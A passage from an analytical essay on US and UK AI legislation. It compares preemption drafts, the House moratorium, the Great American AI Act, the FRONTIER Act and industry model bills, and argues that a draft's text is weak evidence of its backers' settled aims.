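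The movement is divided on prison terms. ControlAI's draft, which includes life sentences, is harsher than CAIP's RAAIA, so CAIP was not alone in wanting to imprison AI developers. But the American groups that supported SB 53, RAISE and the kill switch bill accepted fines as the only penalty. Treating life sentences as the aim of those groups would repeat the mistake people made about the Louisiana abortion bill.

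Later proposals make a new agency look less like the movement's own idea. CAIP kept an agency in both of its bills, but the groups that backed the kill switch bill were content to rely on the Department of Homeland Security, and ControlAI would rely largely on ministers and courts. Meanwhile, politicians with other concerns have asked for a dedicated regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new AI legislation, and its chair, Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator, mainly to protect people from decisions made by AI systems. Sobel's view is not independent of the campaign for a ban, but the committee's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence.

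Licensing was central to RAAIA, so if the bill had stated a settled goal of the movement, groups should have returned to licensing. When it reappeared in the Sanders–Casar bill in 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI would not endorse that bill. This counts against the critics' reading, but it does not entirely reassure people who share their worries. The moderate groups asked for less than licensing, while ControlAI and MIRI asked for more because they want companies to stop building more capable systems, which a licence would still allow.

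## Drafts by industry and opponents of AI regulation

Opponents of AI regulation and companies that sell AI have also written model bills. If critics were right to read RAAIA as a statement of a whole movement's goals, the same method should work on these bills.

### A bill against laws like SB 1047

In 2024 three critics of SB 1047 published a draft federal bill to stop states from enacting laws like it, an approach known as preemption. They were Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center; the lawyer Van Lindberg; and Brian Chau, who ran the advocacy group Alliance for the Future.

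The bill, which Chau described in From the New World, would have Congress declare that AI needs "a cohesive and uniform approach" and that the expertise to regulate national security matters lies with the federal government. On that view, a state that regulated models because they might help someone build a weapon would be taking on a federal responsibility.

Courts would also presume that users, not developers, were responsible when someone misused a model. *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024) gives the example of a Russian speaker who uses ChatGPT to write a phishing email and attacks an American power plant. Under the presumption, the plant's owner could hold the attacker responsible. OpenAI might share the blame, or take all of it, if the attacker could show that a failure of the model caused the harm. A hacker abroad is unlikely to appear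 in court to prove this, so the owner would probably recover nothing.

The bill left states free to legislate on misuse, including fraud, deepfakes and the use of AI in medicine. Chau said the reason was political, because established industries liked their existing rules and would fight a bill that affected them. He added that the drafters had borrowed language from a bipartisan Senate roadmap and from House members of both parties "to build the broadest possible coalition".

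Chilson took RAAIA's harsh clauses as candour and SB 1047's milder ones as disguise. By that standard, the 2024 bill would show that opponents of regulation want AI companies to escape blame, a conclusion with some support because the bill's presumption favours developers. But it would be unfair to treat Chau's remark about coalitions as a confession that he had hidden this aim behind agreeable phrases. Drafters routinely borrow popular wording, and Chau stated his aim bluntly in the same post: "We should make laws like SB 1047 illegal, at least at the State level."

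Chau's explanation limits what a reader can learn from the bill's text. If the drafters chose the findings for their appeal, the findings are weak evidence of the drafters' beliefs. The exemption for deepfake laws is also weak evidence, because Chau defended it as realistic rather than right. Anyone who accepts this about Chau's bill should be equally cautious about inferring the beliefs of SB 1047's drafters from its text.

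### From the moratorium to the Great American AI Act

In May 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into its version of President Trump's tax and spending bill. ARI (2025) warned that the House and Senate proposals would both curb laws like SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites an estimate by Public Citizen, a consumer group, that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving vehicles.

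Alliance for the Future (2025) urged the Senate to keep the House's moratorium language, describing it as a pause on new AI-specific laws that would preserve existing, technology-neutral protections. A year earlier, Chau's bill had left deepfakes to the states, but that exemption turned out not to be a firm limit on what his group would support. The group may have wanted broader preemption all along, or it may have backed the moratorium because that was the bill before Congress.

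When a House committee considered the moratorium, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported it, said that "no one wants this to go on for ten years" and that Congress needed to write its own rules, according to IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban*. The remark resembles Biden's early prediction that his infrastructure plan would shrink, and because Obernolte made it before the moratorium failed, it was not an after-the-fact excuse. But the House text would still have bound the states for ten years if Congress had done nothing more.

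The Senate tried a five-year version, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) cited that vote in a letter opposing the moratorium's revival. House Republican leaders were by then considering adding it to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

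Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed her. They released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

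A draft bill quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still regulate what happens after a company deploys a model. In exchange, large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents, submit to audits, and hire a licensed private organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which then had $15 million.

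Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks, without a federal equivalent for either. Bullock thinks courts would go much further, because they usually look at what a state law does in practice, not only at its wording. The Supreme Court once blocked a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Nobody would conclude that Obernolte and Trahan wanted such systems built. General laws against that material would stay in force, and the wide effect looks like a drafting problem. Readers of RAAIA could have considered the same explanation for its oddest clauses before assuming that CAIP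 wanted every consequence.

The draft is also a poor guide to either sponsor's preferences. Bullock calls it a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Obernolte accepted federal duties that the moratorium lacked, and Trahan accepted broad preemption that she is unlikely to have proposed on her own.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would bar new state duties on developers only in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a route for whistleblowers.

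The FRONTIER Act also contains two features that critics had singled out in RAAIA. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and wilfully violating such an order would be a crime. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The section would also limit the government, because no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. Some companies might welcome that limit after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June.

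Emergency powers and criminal penalties are not reliable signs of a radical faction. Obernolte supported both a year after he voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

Neither text had become law by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing the bar on state duties with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the question will pass to a Democratic House in January.

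| Text | State laws it would block | For how long | New federal duties for developers | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Lindberg and Chau, 2024 | Laws on AI models, like SB 1047 | No limit in Chau's summary | None in Chau's summary | Not enacted |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws specific to AI | Ten years | None | Removed by the Senate |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, private verifiers | Gave way to the FRONTIER Act |
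| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | No limit in the sponsors' summary | The same kinds, plus emergency orders | Pending, with a rewrite proposed |

A federal law that set only a minimum standard would defeat the purpose of the 2024 bill, because California could pass SB 1047 again, and that law would stand as long as it was stricter than the federal one.

### Whether Ball's first bill predicted his later proposals

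In July 2025 Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which favoured regulating the largest AI developers. The paper argued that the law should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, not to models trained with a certain amount of computing power. Insurance and financial regulation already work this way.

Their main evidence came from September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. That month OpenAI released o1, which did better on hard problems by working longer on each one, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model could beat many frontier models at coding, but its training almost certainly used too little computing power for SB 1047 to cover it. A threshold based on a company's spending would not depend on how the company achieved its results.

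Ball and Ramakrishnan took no position on what the companies should have to do, and wrote that their structure would suit strict duties as well as mild ones. But they thought frontier systems might soon pose new dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and that regulation should help the government understand those dangers before they became obvious.

Someone who had read only the 2024 bill would not have predicted this paper. The bill blocks state laws and puts nothing in their place, which fits an author who wants no regulation just as well as one who wants Congress to regulate later and fears that California will act first.

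Ball's June 2024 essay with Alan Rozenshtein was a better guide. They argued that one state should not decide how much risk the whole country accepts. They also rejected blanket immunity for developers and wrote that they did "not necessarily oppose" federal laws on AI models, though they thought nobody yet knew what reasonable safety standards for such models would be. The essay showed that Ball might accept federal regulation, but not that he would soon help design it.

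Ball went further in his own draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It would require any developer that had spent $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous three years to publish a safety framework, including the conditions under which it would stop training or deploying a model. CAIP's 2025 bill also exempted developers below $1 billion, although it counted only spending on training. Within a year, Ball, who had helped write the preemption bill, and CAIP, which had written RAAIA, had come quite close on who should be regulated.

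Ball kept preemption, which suggests that it was closer to a settled goal for him than the details were, but he changed its scope. His statute would stop states for three years from imposing new duties on how developers build and release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. A state could not require developers to disclose safety assessments, for example. But the final SB 1047 centred on a general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophes, which does not seem to fall into any of the four areas. SB 1047, which provoked Ball's 2024 bill, might therefore have partly survived his 2025 one.

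His co-author's organisation, Alliance for the Future, had asked the Senate in May for a moratorium with no federal duties attached. After the defeat, its paper *After Reconciliation* regretted that the country had "chosen fragmentation over coherence". Both men still wanted one national framework, but Ball had specified companies' duties under it. If two people who wrote one short bill together can differ this much, there is little reason to attribute its aims to everyone who opposed SB 1047.

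Parts of Ball's statute resemble the FRONTIER Act. Both would bar "new substantive obligations on" AI developers, and both use a threshold of $1 billion in spending over 36 months, including spending by affiliated companies. The four-word match would score only 12 points under the Smith-Waterman method described earlier, which is no evidence of copying. The shared threshold makes a connection more likely, but both drafts could have taken it from a common source. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and criminal penalties have no counterpart in Ball's safety provisions, so they should not be attributed to him.

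### Bills from ALEC, Workday and OpenAI

ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act dates from August 2024, according to *CNTR AISLE Framework V1* (2025), a list of AI bills that researchers at Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility assessed. The act would set up a state office for AI policy and a "learning laboratory", where companies could test products while the state relaxed some of its rules. It follows a law that Utah passed earlier that year.

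ALEC also has a model Right to Compute Act, which would let a state restrict people's lawful use of their own computers only when necessary to serve a compelling public interest, and only as narrowly as possible. Courts use a similar test for laws that limit free speech, and many of them fail. In April 2025, Montana became the first state to enact a right to compute. A state registry of AI chips like the one in RAAIA would be hard to defend under such a law, though Congress could still create a federal one.

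Read separately, as critics read RAAIA, these models suggest opposite aims. Much of the new office's work under the first model would be to relieve companies of rules, so the model does not show that ALEC wants a new AI bureaucracy. The second model might suggest that ALEC wants almost no government control of AI, which is closer to the truth but too strong. Montana's law also requires operators to write a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure, so its supporters accepted at least one new duty. Like ALEC's other models, these two show what ALEC hopes to pass, not what each of its corporate members wants.

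Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and screen job applicants. Its model bill, which the Brown researchers date to March 2024, would have required companies to check for discrimination in automated tools that help make important decisions such as hiring. Workday may well have wanted the government to regulate its products, but for business reasons. A company that sells the same software in every state benefits from similar rules in each, especially rules it wrote. A job applicant was also suing Workday at the time over alleged discrimination by its screening tools, which gave the company a reason to show that it took the problem seriously.

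OpenAI has pursued the same kind of uniformity without publishing a model bill. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls the plan "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, the company asks large states to pass matching laws that would create a national standard. Lehane claimed success in California and New York, whose laws largely reflect OpenAI's preferences. In 2026 OpenAI also endorsed an Illinois bill that added mandatory outside audits.

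Nathan Calvin of Encode, the safety group that had sponsored SB 53, said OpenAI had worked to weaken the earlier state bills and that he would have expected it to ask Illinois to leave out the audits. Calvin had fought the company for two years and had better evidence than any draft could provide, but he still misjudged what it would accept. He thought the company might have changed its approach after seeing that some of its tactics were not working.

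### Sponsors, money and success

CAIP had no sponsor for RAAIA when it published the bill, and Chau's announcement named none for the 2024 preemption bill. A few people wrote each bill without yet having to persuade a legislator, so both deserve the same caution.

Unlike the other texts, the moratorium passed a chamber of Congress. That makes it better evidence of what its leading supporters would have enacted, but not of what everyone who voted for it wanted. It was a short passage in a very long budget bill, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative, said afterwards that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it and would have opposed it. The Senate voted on the moratorium separately, and 99 senators voted to remove it. That count overstates the opposition, since it includes Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium and voted to remove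 it once he had lost.

The cases differ more sharply in funding. CAIP could not raise the $1.6 million a year it needed. Politico reports that political groups backed by Meta and Google spent $10.7 million, more than six times that amount, on ten races for the California legislature. Another group, funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent well over $1 million against the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Spending on this scale is evidence that the donors wanted friendlier legislators, but it does not show whether they preferred a ten-year moratorium, a weak federal law or a set of matching state laws.

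Preemption seems more likely than licensing to have been a settled goal, because its supporters kept returning to it. After the Senate defeat they tried the defence bill, the executive order and then, in March 2026, a White House framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration, many House Republicans and much of the technology lobby wanted preemption, but not everyone in the industry did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium.

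Critics of these texts have mostly argued about their effects. When the Great American AI Act appeared, Insurance Journal reported Public Citizen's objection that it would leave oversight to a federal government that had "repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections". A supporter could respond by pointing to the draft's audits and penalties. Both sides could make these arguments without knowing Obernolte's private motives.
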